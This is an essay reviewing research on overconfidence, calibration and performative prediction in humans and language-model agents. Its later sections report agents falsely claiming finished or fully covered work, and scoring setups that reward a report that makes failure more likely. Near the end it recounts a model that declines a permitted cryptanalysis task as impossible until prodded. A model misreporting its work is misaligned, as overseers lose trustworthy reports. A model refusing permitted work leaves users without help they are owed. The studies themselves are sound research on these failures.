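Confidence may even make performance worse. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) found that people practising an air traffic control task did worse when they were more confident about it than usual. *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014), an experiment by Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues that compared different people, found that higher self-efficacy reduced motivation and the quality of the work, but increased the number of tasks people took on. The paper suggests that lower motivation led people to take on more tasks, presumably because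 they spent less effort on each.

Albert Bandura, who developed the theory of self-efficacy, listed 20 faults in Vancouver's earlier studies. For example, he said that the rounds of a guessing game used in one study were unconnected. Vancouver replies on his Ohio University website that 15 of the criticisms are false or mostly false and that the other five are true but trivial.

Tenney and colleagues describe an older experiment that fits Vancouver's result. A researcher gave 64 students false feedback about how they compared with their peers on a verbal task. The feedback affected how many problems they completed but not how many they got right. In the Waldo test, too, confidence affected how much people did more clearly than how well they did it.

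### Which optimistic beliefs help

In *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (2018), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti thinks that a belief helps when it keeps someone working towards a goal after setbacks, however realistic it is. She argues that psychologists have paid too much attention to how far optimistic beliefs depart from reality. One common view is that only accurate beliefs help people succeed, and another is that false beliefs help as long as the distortion is small.

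Her main examples involve large distortions. In one study, men who knew they had HIV were more confident of avoiding AIDS than men who knew they did not have it, and the more optimistic men were more willing to change how they lived to protect their health. Some women with breast cancer insisted that they were cured even though their medical records showed the disease progressing, and such beliefs were associated with good psychological adjustment. Couples who idealised each other had happier and more stable relationships, partly because they came to live up to each other's image of them.

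Bortolotti uses the students in Robins and Beer's study as an example of optimism that doesn't help. When the students got lower grades than they expected, they decided that grades mattered less. Bortolotti contrasts beliefs such as "I can fix this", which involve accepting that there is a problem, with a sense of invulnerability, which leaves people unprepared for one.

Her account explains why equally unrealistic beliefs can have opposite effects, but most of her evidence is correlational. Men who already looked after themselves had better grounds for optimism. The women's good psychological adjustment doesn't mean they lived longer. The Waldo experiment also shows that sustaining effort isn't enough unless the extra effort is worth making, because the encouraged group kept going and gained very little.

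The account also does not show that a belief must be unrealistic to keep people going. The belief "I can fix this" may be true. Someone who knows that the odds are poor but the prize is large also has a reason to continue, as Galef's company founders did. Bortolotti notes that optimistic beliefs sometimes prove correct. She considers them irrational because people accept good news and dismiss bad news to keep them.

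She also distinguishes positive illusions from dispositional optimism, a general tendency to expect good outcomes. Psychologists measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best". People who score high tend to deal with setbacks constructively and do not deny obstacles, so this form of optimism seems compatible with accurate beliefs about the task. Tenney and colleagues measured dispositional optimism before the Waldo test. More optimistic people searched somewhat longer (a correlation of 0.18) but did not find significantly more Waldos (a correlation of 0.05).

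Bortolotti urges caution about correcting people's illusions, and a later study of teenagers gives some support for this (Roy-Chowdhury, 2024). The teenagers remembered their mathematics grades as better than they were, and the error increased with time. They were also more likely to be overconfident about their next grade when they remembered the last one as higher than it was. Simulations based on these data suggest that accurate information could make students, especially low achievers, worse off unless something else protects their self-esteem. No one has tested this by correcting students' memories.

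### What carries over to a machine

The best-supported benefit of positive illusions is improved mood, which also has the least obvious use in an agent. People may need to feel hopeful to keep working, but a developer can keep a program running without making it feel anything. Still, language models learn from human writing, in which discouraged people often give up. A long record of failed attempts might lead a model to write as if it were discouraged, and only experiments on models can show whether it does.

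A developer can change an agent's persistence directly. Tenney and colleagues had to mislead people about their skill to make them search 21% longer, but a developer who wants the climate agent to search longer can extend its time limit or tell it how much the answer is worth. Unlike Roy-Chowdhury's teenagers, the agent can also consult a complete log of its failures, so it doesn't need to forget them to keep going.

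The experiments on performance give little reason to expect that making an agent more confident will make it more capable. Any gain would have to come from what the agent does differently, such as starting tasks it would have refused or making more attempts. The value of more attempts depends on the task. A programmer who reads the error message after each failed attempt has new information for the next one, but searching the same picture again may achieve little. Confidence could also make an agent put less effort into each step, as it did for the people in Vancouver's experiment. For example, a coding agent that was sure its program worked might skip the tests.

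The effect of overconfidence on other people may apply most directly to AI agents, because people read the agents' reports. People who overrated themselves made a better impression on strangers than on those who knew them. If the same is true of agents, one that exaggerates its chances of success will be most convincing to a research group that has never used it and has no record of how its past forecasts turned out.

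## Beliefs that change the odds they describe

The stopping model assumed that an agent's confidence has no effect on its performance, and the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty made a similar assumption about the confidence the agent reports. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the philosopher William James describes a case where confidence does affect performance. A climber in the Alps can escape from a ledge only by a dangerous leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, he jumps firmly and lands. If he is afraid, or thinks it wrong to act on an untested belief, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

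*Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) presents the passage as a case of a belief that makes itself true. More evidence about the climber's ability would not settle whether he will land the jump, because that depends partly on what he concludes. But the example assumes that confidence steadies his feet without making him careless, and that he has to jump. If he could wait safely for a rescue party, confidence that raised his chance of landing from 30% to 60% might still lead him to die in a jump he didn't need to make.

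### When a calibrated belief isn't unique

Let f(c) be the chance of success when an agent's confidence is c. The agent is calibrated if c = f(c), meaning that c is a fixed point of f.

If an agent with confidence c succeeds with probability f(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c, the only calibrated confidence is 0.4. An agent with a confidence of 0.8 succeeds 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.2 but succeeds more often than the calibrated agent. If it lowers its confidence to 0.6 to match its record, its success rate falls to 50%. Lowering its confidence again to 0.5 reduces its success rate to 45%, and further corrections bring both numbers towards 40%. Each correction matches the agent's confidence to its past results but makes its future results worse.

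In other cases, more than one belief is calibrated. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.1 when its confidence is below 0.5, and 0.7 otherwise. Then confidences of 0.1 and 0.7 are both calibrated. Accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other, but anyone who wants the task done should prefer 0.7. If the agent corrects its confidence from experience, it will settle at 0.1 if it starts at 0.45, and at 0.7 if it starts at 0.5.

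There may also be no calibrated belief. An agent that skips its tests when it feels sure might succeed 70% of the time when its confidence is below 0.5 and 30% of the time otherwise. No confidence it could have would then match its success rate. This can happen only if f, which maps confidence to success rate, jumps. A continuous f always has at least one fixed point, and it has exactly one if the absolute value of its slope never exceeds some constant less than 1.

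### A lawyer who forgets his defeats

Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, put the climber's situation into an economic model. A lawyer receives a series of cases. Winning is worth 1, and he takes a case if his estimated chance of winning is at least as large as what the case will cost him. His confidence comes from the share of past cases he remembers winning, and greater confidence makes him more likely to win. But he dismisses some defeats as flukes, perhaps blaming the jury, and leaves them out of his tally. If he wins a share w of his cases and leaves out a share g of his defeats, he remembers winning

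w / [w + (1 − g)(1 − w)].

Compte and Postlewaite proved that if confidence improves a lawyer's chances at all, some overconfidence always helps him in the long run. Starting from an accurate belief, a slight rise in confidence improves his odds in every case he takes. It also leads him to take cases he should refuse, but at first there are few of these and he loses very little on each.

Larger biases can do harm. Here is an example with f(c) = 0.3 + 0.25c and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

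| Lawyer's confidence | Chance of winning | Average gain per case offered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (calibrated) | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.090 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.080 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.050 |

The best confidence is 0.6, which he reaches by forgetting five of every eleven defeats. At 0.8, the losses from badly chosen cases cancel the whole benefit.

The lawyer benefits from confidence in court, but gains nothing from overestimating his chances when he chooses cases. If he could feel certain in court and still choose cases using his true 55% chance, he would gain about 0.151 per case offered, far more than any single belief gives him. Compte and Postlewaite say that being able to hold two such contradictory beliefs would clearly make a person better off. They doubt that people can fully do this, because someone who reconsiders his chances may remember the defeats he had forgotten.

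Their result depends on the lawyer's state of mind affecting things he can't consciously control, such as trembling or loss of concentration. If he could decide to speak firmly, he wouldn't need the belief. The feedback he gets also has to be vague enough for the bias to persist. They contrast him with someone who sets his watch fast to avoid being late, and who soon notices and allows for the difference.

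How much confidence affects performance is an empirical question. Compte and Postlewaite cite experiments in which anxiety or low mood made people do worse, but acknowledge that only about half of this research supports their assumption that this state of mind comes from past results on similar tasks. In Tenney and colleagues' experiments, encouragement did not reliably improve performance, which suggests that f was nearly flat on those tasks. When f is completely flat, the bias's only effect is to make the lawyer take bad cases. If confidence makes people less careful, as Vancouver's work suggests it can, the same reasoning favours slight underconfidence.

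### Confidence as a remedy for weak self-control

Confidence can also help by getting people to start, even if it doesn't improve how well they perform. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole assume that people don't know their own ability, that effort brings greater returns to people with more ability, and that people give too much weight to the present.

Suppose a task takes effort worth 3 and success brings a reward worth 10 later. A person planning ahead should choose to do it if his chance of success is above 30%. When the time comes, he counts later rewards at only 60% of their value, so the 10 feels like 6 and he starts only if his chance is above 50%. If he correctly believes his chance is 40%, he will plan to do the task and then put it off.

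Such a person may be better off not knowing his exact chance. If it is equally likely to be 40% or 70%, his estimate is 55% and he gets to work. Finding out that it is 40% would stop him, and he would lose an expected gain of 1. His 55% is calibrated, so the belief that helps him is vague but not false. But if the two possibilities were 20% and 90%, he should find out, because at 20% the task isn't worth doing. Bénabou and Tirole show that if he didn't put excessive weight on the present, information would never make him worse off.

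People in their model can also try to forget bad news, but they know that they tend to do this. Someone who always forgets bad news learns nothing from remembering none, so his estimate stays at 55% even when his chance is really 70%. If the work turns out to take effort worth 3.6, he needs a chance of at least 60% to start, so he skips a task he would have done if he could trust his memory. Bénabou and Tirole find that self-deception helps only when this self-doubt rarely prevents worthwhile work. They also consider tasks where ability can replace effort, such as a pass-or-fail exam. A confident student may study less for one, so playing down past successes can help.

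Present bias, like the fixed 20% threshold in the stopping model, is a fault in the decision rule, so correcting the rule is safer than inflating the belief. Correcting the rule wouldn't help the lawyer, because he would perform worse if he were less confident, however well he chose his cases.

### Scoring a report that affects the outcome

An agent might state its confidence before it begins, and the number might then determine how hard it works. If its chance of success is again 0.2 + 0.5c, its expected Brier loss for reporting c is

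f(c)(1 − c)² + [1 − f(c)]c² = 0.2 + 0.1c.

| Report | Chance of success | Expected Brier loss | Success minus Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 (calibrated) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

An agent scored only on Brier loss does best by reporting 0. It then succeeds 20% of the time, so its report is wrong, but it gets a better score than the calibrated agent. The f(1 − f) part of the loss, which a report normally can't change, now depends on the report, so the agent can reduce it by making failure more likely.

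Adding a reward for success creates the opposite problem. Success minus Brier loss equals 0.4c, which is highest when the agent reports certainty, though it then succeeds only 70% of the time. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the best report is 1 if the Brier loss counts less than five times as much as success and 0 if it counts more. At exactly five times, every report scores the same. Training that rewards both success and calibration can have this problem if the agent reports before it does the work.

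The distortion disappears if the report doesn't influence the actor. Suppose the actor's confidence stays at 0.8, so it succeeds 60% of the time, and a separate report r goes to the research group. The expected loss is 0.24 + (r − 0.6)², which is lowest when r = 0.6, the true probability of success. Adding a reward for success doesn't change the best report, because r doesn't affect success.

Keeping two numbers is not enough if the forecasting score also trains the actor. The loss is then lowest when the actor has no confidence and the system honestly reports its true 20% success rate, so the system learns to fail predictably.

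### Performative prediction

A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it describes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest forecast as one that matches the forecaster's beliefs after making it, which makes it a fixed point. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers act on the prediction, any of three forecasts, 10%, 60% or 90%, would be accurate if published.

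They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score, has cases where there is a single honest forecast but a dishonest one gets a better expected score. If f is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and the best-scoring choice. Chan (2022) likewise found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions.

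The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for the Brier score and yes-or-no events, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting chance is at most the steepest slope of f times the report's distance from 50%. The following cases all have a calibrated confidence of 0.4:

| f(c) | Best-scoring report | Resulting chance of success |
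|---|---|---|
| 0.32 + 0.2c | 37% | 39% |
| 0.24 + 0.4c | 20% | 32% |
| 0.20 + 0.5c | 0% | 20% |

A developer could therefore ignore a weak effect but not a strong one. Oesterheld and colleagues also constructed scoring rules for yes-or-no events that bring the best report arbitrarily close to honest if the slope of f has a known bound. But these rules must penalise the same error far more heavily in some parts of the probability range than in others, which makes them impractical for training. For three or more outcomes, such as "finished", "partly finished" and "failed", no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

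Developers can avoid the incentive by holding the outcome's odds fixed while training adjusts the forecast. They record what happened after the agent's old forecasts, train new forecasts to fit those results, and repeat. A forecast that no longer changes under this procedure is called performatively stable, and under a strictly proper score it must be honest. It differs from a performatively optimal forecast, which scores best when its own effect on the outcome is counted.

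The agents in the earlier examples that corrected themselves from experience were following this procedure. When there were two calibrated beliefs, 0.1 and 0.7, the starting point determined which one they reached. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this procedure safer than letting an AI system choose the fixed point that gives it the best score. Under the Brier score, the system would choose 0.1, which has an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for 0.7. But a procedure that ignores the forecast's influence can also settle on 0.1, so someone who wants the task done has to choose a starting point that leads to 0.7.

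Philosophers have debated a similar problem. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a woman who can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, but if she is certain that it isn't, all ten will come out. By denying what she sees, she can predict the other ten perfectly. Her total Brier loss is then 1, compared with 2.5 if she believes what she sees.

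Konek and Levinstein reply that we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, and the act of adopting it by its effects. Denying that the child is there may be useful, but the resulting belief is still irrational. Similarly, adopting a confidence of 0.8 in the linear example may be useful even though that confidence is still inaccurate. The choice between 0.1 and 0.7 is purely practical, since either would be accurate once adopted.

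### Forecasts that state their conditions

A report can also affect success through the people who read it. If the climate agent says "10%" and the group ends the project, the chance of success falls to zero, even if the number had no effect on the agent's own work. The agent could instead say "10% if I use the remaining four hours", which remains accurate whatever the group decides.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a conditional forecast always has a correct answer if the forecast influences the outcome only through the stated condition. But scoring can still reward dishonesty. To apply one of their examples to the climate agent, suppose one method has a 50% chance of finding the cause, another has a 25% chance, and the group picks whichever the agent rates higher. An honest agent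 has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If it falsely gives the better method a 20% chance, the group picks the worse one, for which the agent's honest 25% forecast has an expected loss of only about 0.19. The group never tries the better method, so the agent's record looks perfectly calibrated.

Boeken and colleagues solve this by rewarding the agent mainly for the result and adding a forecasting score too small to outweigh the difference between methods. If the agent earns 1 for success and 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss) for its forecast, it averages 0.65 with an honest forecast and about 0.41 with the false one. The same combination failed in the linear example because the report there directly changed the chance of success, whereas here each method's chance stays fixed whatever the agent says.

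They also propose scoring only the calibration part of the loss, (c − f)², which removes the reward for predictable failure. In the linear example, this part is zero only when the agent reports 0.4. The developer has to estimate it from repeated outcomes and correct for chance variation. If an agent says "80%" for ten comparable tasks and succeeds at six, the raw squared gap is 0.04 and the corrected estimate is 0.04 − (0.6 × 0.4)/9, or about 0.013. Adding a reward for success would still encourage some exaggeration. If success earns 1 and the calibration penalty is 10(c − f)², the agent scores best by reporting 50%, which gives it a 45% chance of success.

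### What would have to be true of a machine

An AI agent can benefit from overconfidence as the lawyer does only if some internal state or stated number affects the quality of its work. This can happen in a language model because an estimate it writes down can become part of the text it reads at later steps. Jiang and colleagues' experiment on backtracking suggests that an internal state can also change how a model works. But a change in behaviour may not improve results, and f could slope upward on some tasks and downward on others.

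The benefit must also come from something the developer can't change directly. If confidence only makes the agent more persistent, the developer can extend its time limit instead, and the agent can forecast its chances of success under each limit. The agent's situation is closer to the lawyer's if confidence affects something harder to specify, such as how carefully the agent reads an error message. Even then, the inflated belief will last only if nobody corrects it against the agent's record.

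Bénabou and Tirole's argument applies only to an agent that gives later rewards less weight than its developer wants. Training that penalises each step too heavily could produce such an agent, but the developer could then reduce the penalty instead of inflating the agent's confidence.

The scoring distortion can arise even if the agent doesn't know f or plan to manipulate anything. If the agent reports before it works, and training adjusts both the report and the work according to the final score, reinforcement learning can favour reports that tend to come before high scores. If the agent reports after finishing but before anyone checks the result, the report can no longer change the outcome, and the Brier score again rewards honesty. That timing works for a claim that a program is correct, but the climate group needs its estimate while there is still time to stop.

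## How well language-model agents forecast their own success

The climate group needs an estimate it can use before the work is over. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of the chance of success at every stage of 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. Three models attempted each task, in runs of up to roughly 15 minutes. The estimates came from a separate copy of the same model, which could read files but not change them.

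Before the agent started work, this forecaster received the task and the existing code. During the work, it received the log of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it received the patch, which is the agent's proposed change to the code. In another condition, it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving its forecast. The table shows the average forecast, with the AUC in brackets.

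| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
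| After a bug hunt | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After doing the work, all three models forecast at least twice their actual success rate. Most of their errors were overestimates. For failed runs, 62% of forecasts put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of forecasts for successful runs put it below 30%.

Seeing the patch didn't help the forecaster tell successful runs from failed ones. The AUC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, although with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences could be due to chance. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

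A second opinion from another company's model wouldn't have helped much. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Doubt partway through a run

Forecasts usually fell as a run went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. The forecasts fell by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop doesn't seem to come from models discovering that the work is going badly. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38.

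Suppose a user stopped every Claude run whose forecast fell below some level, and this ended half the runs. If doubt is equally common in successful and failed runs, the user would lose about half of the 27 successes along with half of the 73 failures. The remaining runs would still succeed 27% of the time, the same as if the user had stopped half the runs at random. An agent that quits because of such doubt, as some models do, makes the same mistake. In the stopping model, growing doubt was worth acting on because failures are more common when a task is impossible. Here the average forecast moved closer to the actual success rate for a while, but the forecasts became no better at predicting which runs would fail.

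Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUC rose to 0.64 by the halfway point, though its average forecast was still 80%.

Kaddour and colleagues' forecaster read a log of another copy's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent to predict its own success. They first had models from three families estimate, without attempting a solution, their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't (AUC above 0.5). Stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

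They then gave ten models 499 longer programming tasks, allowing up to 70 actions on each, and asked for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. It later fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

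Confidence fell in one study and often rose in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues' prompt asked the forecaster to look for signs of confusion in the log, which may have encouraged doubt. Users need to know how a model's forecasts usually drift before they can treat a change in its confidence as evidence about the task.

Some agents rarely revise their forecasts. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) examines eight models controlling agents that move around and handle objects. From one report to the next, the models kept the same forecast of the final outcome 87.5% of the time. In 90.9% of those cases, they forecast that the agent would meet every requirement. Their confidence in an unchanged forecast rose after they reported progress, though it rose less when the reported progress was false.

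### Whether models act on their forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would have earned 50 cents per contract offered. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before seeing the next offer.

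Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, but some had learned to earn more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts over time, down to about half by the fifth offer. Its stated confidence fell much less and its AUC didn't improve, so it profited mainly by being more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices and continued to earn about nothing.

The models' choices were approximately rational given their forecasts. Each model accepted nearly every contract above a certain confidence threshold and declined nearly every one below it. A threshold of 50% would have maximised expected profit if the forecasts were accurate. The models used a higher one, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. The higher threshold partly offset their inflated forecasts. In the stopping model, by contrast, an inflated belief made up for a fixed quitting threshold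 of 20%.

A model that reports an 80% chance of success but acts on a private estimate of 50% would make the same choices as a risk-averse model that acts on its reported 80%. The experiment can't separate the two, so it doesn't establish that the models acted on the forecasts they reported. The models also wrote the forecast and the decision in a single line, forecast first, so the forecast may have influenced the decision.

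### When confidence becomes informative

In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported how early in a run confidence begins to predict failure, based on tests of five open models answering hard questions that mostly required long web searches. Halfway through a run, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. At that point, no measure of uncertainty they tried had an average AUC above 0.60, including measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Every measure was still below 0.70 with 90% of the run complete, but stated confidence reached an AUC of 0.85 at the last step.

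The change matters to anyone who wants an alarm for failing runs. Suppose a supervisor flags every run in which the agent's confidence is below 90%:

| | Share of failures flagged | Share of flagged runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 96% | 64% |
| At the end | 76% | 88% |

The halfway alarm catches almost every failure only because it flags almost every run. About 62% of all runs fail, so a supervisor learns almost nothing from a flag.

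Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low. They compared this with making the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence drops during the run. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models they tested, on all three sets of questions. But the climate group couldn't restart if a single attempt took the whole eight hours.

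Confidence became informative earlier in command-line programming tasks, where agents changed approach less often. Halfway through these tasks, the AUC for three models was between 0.66 and 0.78. A high AUC across many tasks can still be misleading, because an agent may only be recognising which tasks are hard. Hathidara found that an agent trained to forecast its success learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising hard tasks is enough for choosing what to attempt, but an agent deciding whether to abandon an attempt has to know how that attempt is going.

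Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had agents find and operate published scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They ran every combination of model, instructions and time limit five times. In 42% of these combinations, the agent finished on some runs and not on others. Even a perfect forecaster who knew only the task and settings would therefore sometimes have had to give a probability of success well away from 0% and 100%.

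### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration, or relabelling forecasts in the light of past results, can correct a uniform bias but can't add discrimination.

Kaddour and colleagues' bug hunt lowered GPT's forecasts almost equally for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that didn't (12 points). It reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and actual success rates among similar forecasts, from 0.42 to 0.30, while ordinary statistical recalibration reduced it to 0.01. But recalibration left the AUC at 0.58, so most of the corrected forecasts must lie fairly close to the 35% base rate. They would be accurate on average but of little use for deciding which patches to check.

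The bug hunt may have helped the other two models distinguish failed patches from successful ones. It lowered Claude's forecasts by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The difference between failed and successful patches was not statistically significant for either model.

The clearest example of forecasts that were far too high but still ranked problems usefully comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They then removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, which implies about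 54 solutions. It solved nine, with proofs checked by computer.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The AUC was 0.71, however, so the forecasts ranked problems better than chance, which is useful in practice. Suppose an attempt uses one unit of resources and a solution is worth ten, so that an attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%. A user who took the forecasts literally would attempt all 87 problems, solve 9, and gain 90 − 87 = 3 units. A user who had learned that the real break-even point was a forecast of 70% would attempt only the top 26, solve 6, and gain 60 − 26 = 34.

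That figure is too optimistic, because the same results were used to choose the cut-off and to test it. There were also only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof. The size of the bias may not be typical either, because the model picked problems it rated highly, which tends to select overestimates (maximisation bias).

### A correction for one model can mislead on another

How much a user should correct a model's forecast depends on the model. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had three models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone, then had each model attempt every task 32 times. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a leading open model, was overconfident by 13 points, while two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were overconfident by 22 and 38. On the harder benchmark, all three lowered their forecasts too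 little, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points.

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on one task. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

Claude Opus 5, a newer model, usually rated its work too low after rebuilding programs from their compiled versions, typically by more than 10 points out of 100. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. GPT-5.6 Sol usually rated its work too high on the same tasks, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50.

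This is weak evidence that Opus 5 generally underrates itself. It scored about 97 on these tasks, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. On one program where the two models' true scores were only 7 and 14.5, both guessed about 70. Also, a self-score estimates how much of a job the agent completed, not its probability of success. But a user who subtracted 20 points from every model's self-score would make Opus 5's usual error worse.

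### False claims that the work is done

Forecasts can be wrong because the future is uncertain, but an agent has much less excuse for misreporting its past work, which is recorded in its own log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Each collection was short enough for the model to read all at once.

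Agents left at least one file unreviewed in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered every file; in 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

The models misled readers in different ways. When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap 41% of the time and falsely claimed to have covered everything the other 59%. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 66%. A test that counted only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look the most honest of the 12 models, although its reports misled readers more often than Opus 5's.

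How often agents falsely claim success also depends on the type of task. Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs by customer-service agents. In airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the runs that failed. In telecom tasks, where the customer must also carry out some steps, the figure was 3%. Agents may make fewer false claims when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work, but Advani's comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

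Other language models were not good at checking the reports. None of the five judges Advani tried had an AUC above 0.65, and confident closing language swayed them even when the log contradicted it. A simple program based on word frequencies reached 0.83, but only 0.69 on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on.

Many false reports describe real work that falls short of the request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69% of the false claims it collected as overstated success. In one case, an agent merged changes and reported that it was done. It had passed 225 tests, which gave it some reason to be confident, but it had put the result in the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. In another, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything.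 The user's screen still requested 100 results at a time, so searching again would not show everything.

Telling agents to check their work does little to correct their overconfidence. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt asked for verification, and the strongest version told agents not to submit without convincing evidence. About three quarters of agents still checked only the format of their answer, and on average they still overestimated their scores. Fuller task instructions reduced the error, as did a tool that scored the answer against the correct solution. Few users could supply such a tool, but a developer could often provide a weaker check, such as examples with known answers.

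Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion contradicted it. If the climate agent's reports follow this pattern, the group should check "I found the cause" more carefully than "I haven't found it yet".

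## Agents that give up too early and agents that do not stop

Some language-model agents give up on tasks they could have finished, even though agents usually overrate their work. Others persist for too long, and a single model can make both mistakes.

### A model that judged its task impossible

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an agent that almost gave up too early. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, to improve on the best known attack on deliberately weakened versions of AES, a standard method of encrypting data. Cryptographers study these versions to learn how secure the full version is. The researcher had built software that let the model propose and test ideas, but at first the model would not work on the problem because it judged improvement impossible. It ended one early run by writing that AES was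 the most studied cipher of its kind and that there was nothing easy to find.

The researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and that they need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own setup to tell agents to look for new ideas, and it came up with some for one weakened version. The researcher next asked why it wasn't working on a harder version, then sent only three more substantive messages. In these, the researcher rejected the simple attacks the model was still searching for, refused its request to switch to a different cipher, and repeated that the aim was hard findings, not easy ones. A few days later the model found the idea behind an attack at least 200 times faster than the best previous one. The whole effort used about a billion output tokens and cost roughly $100,000.

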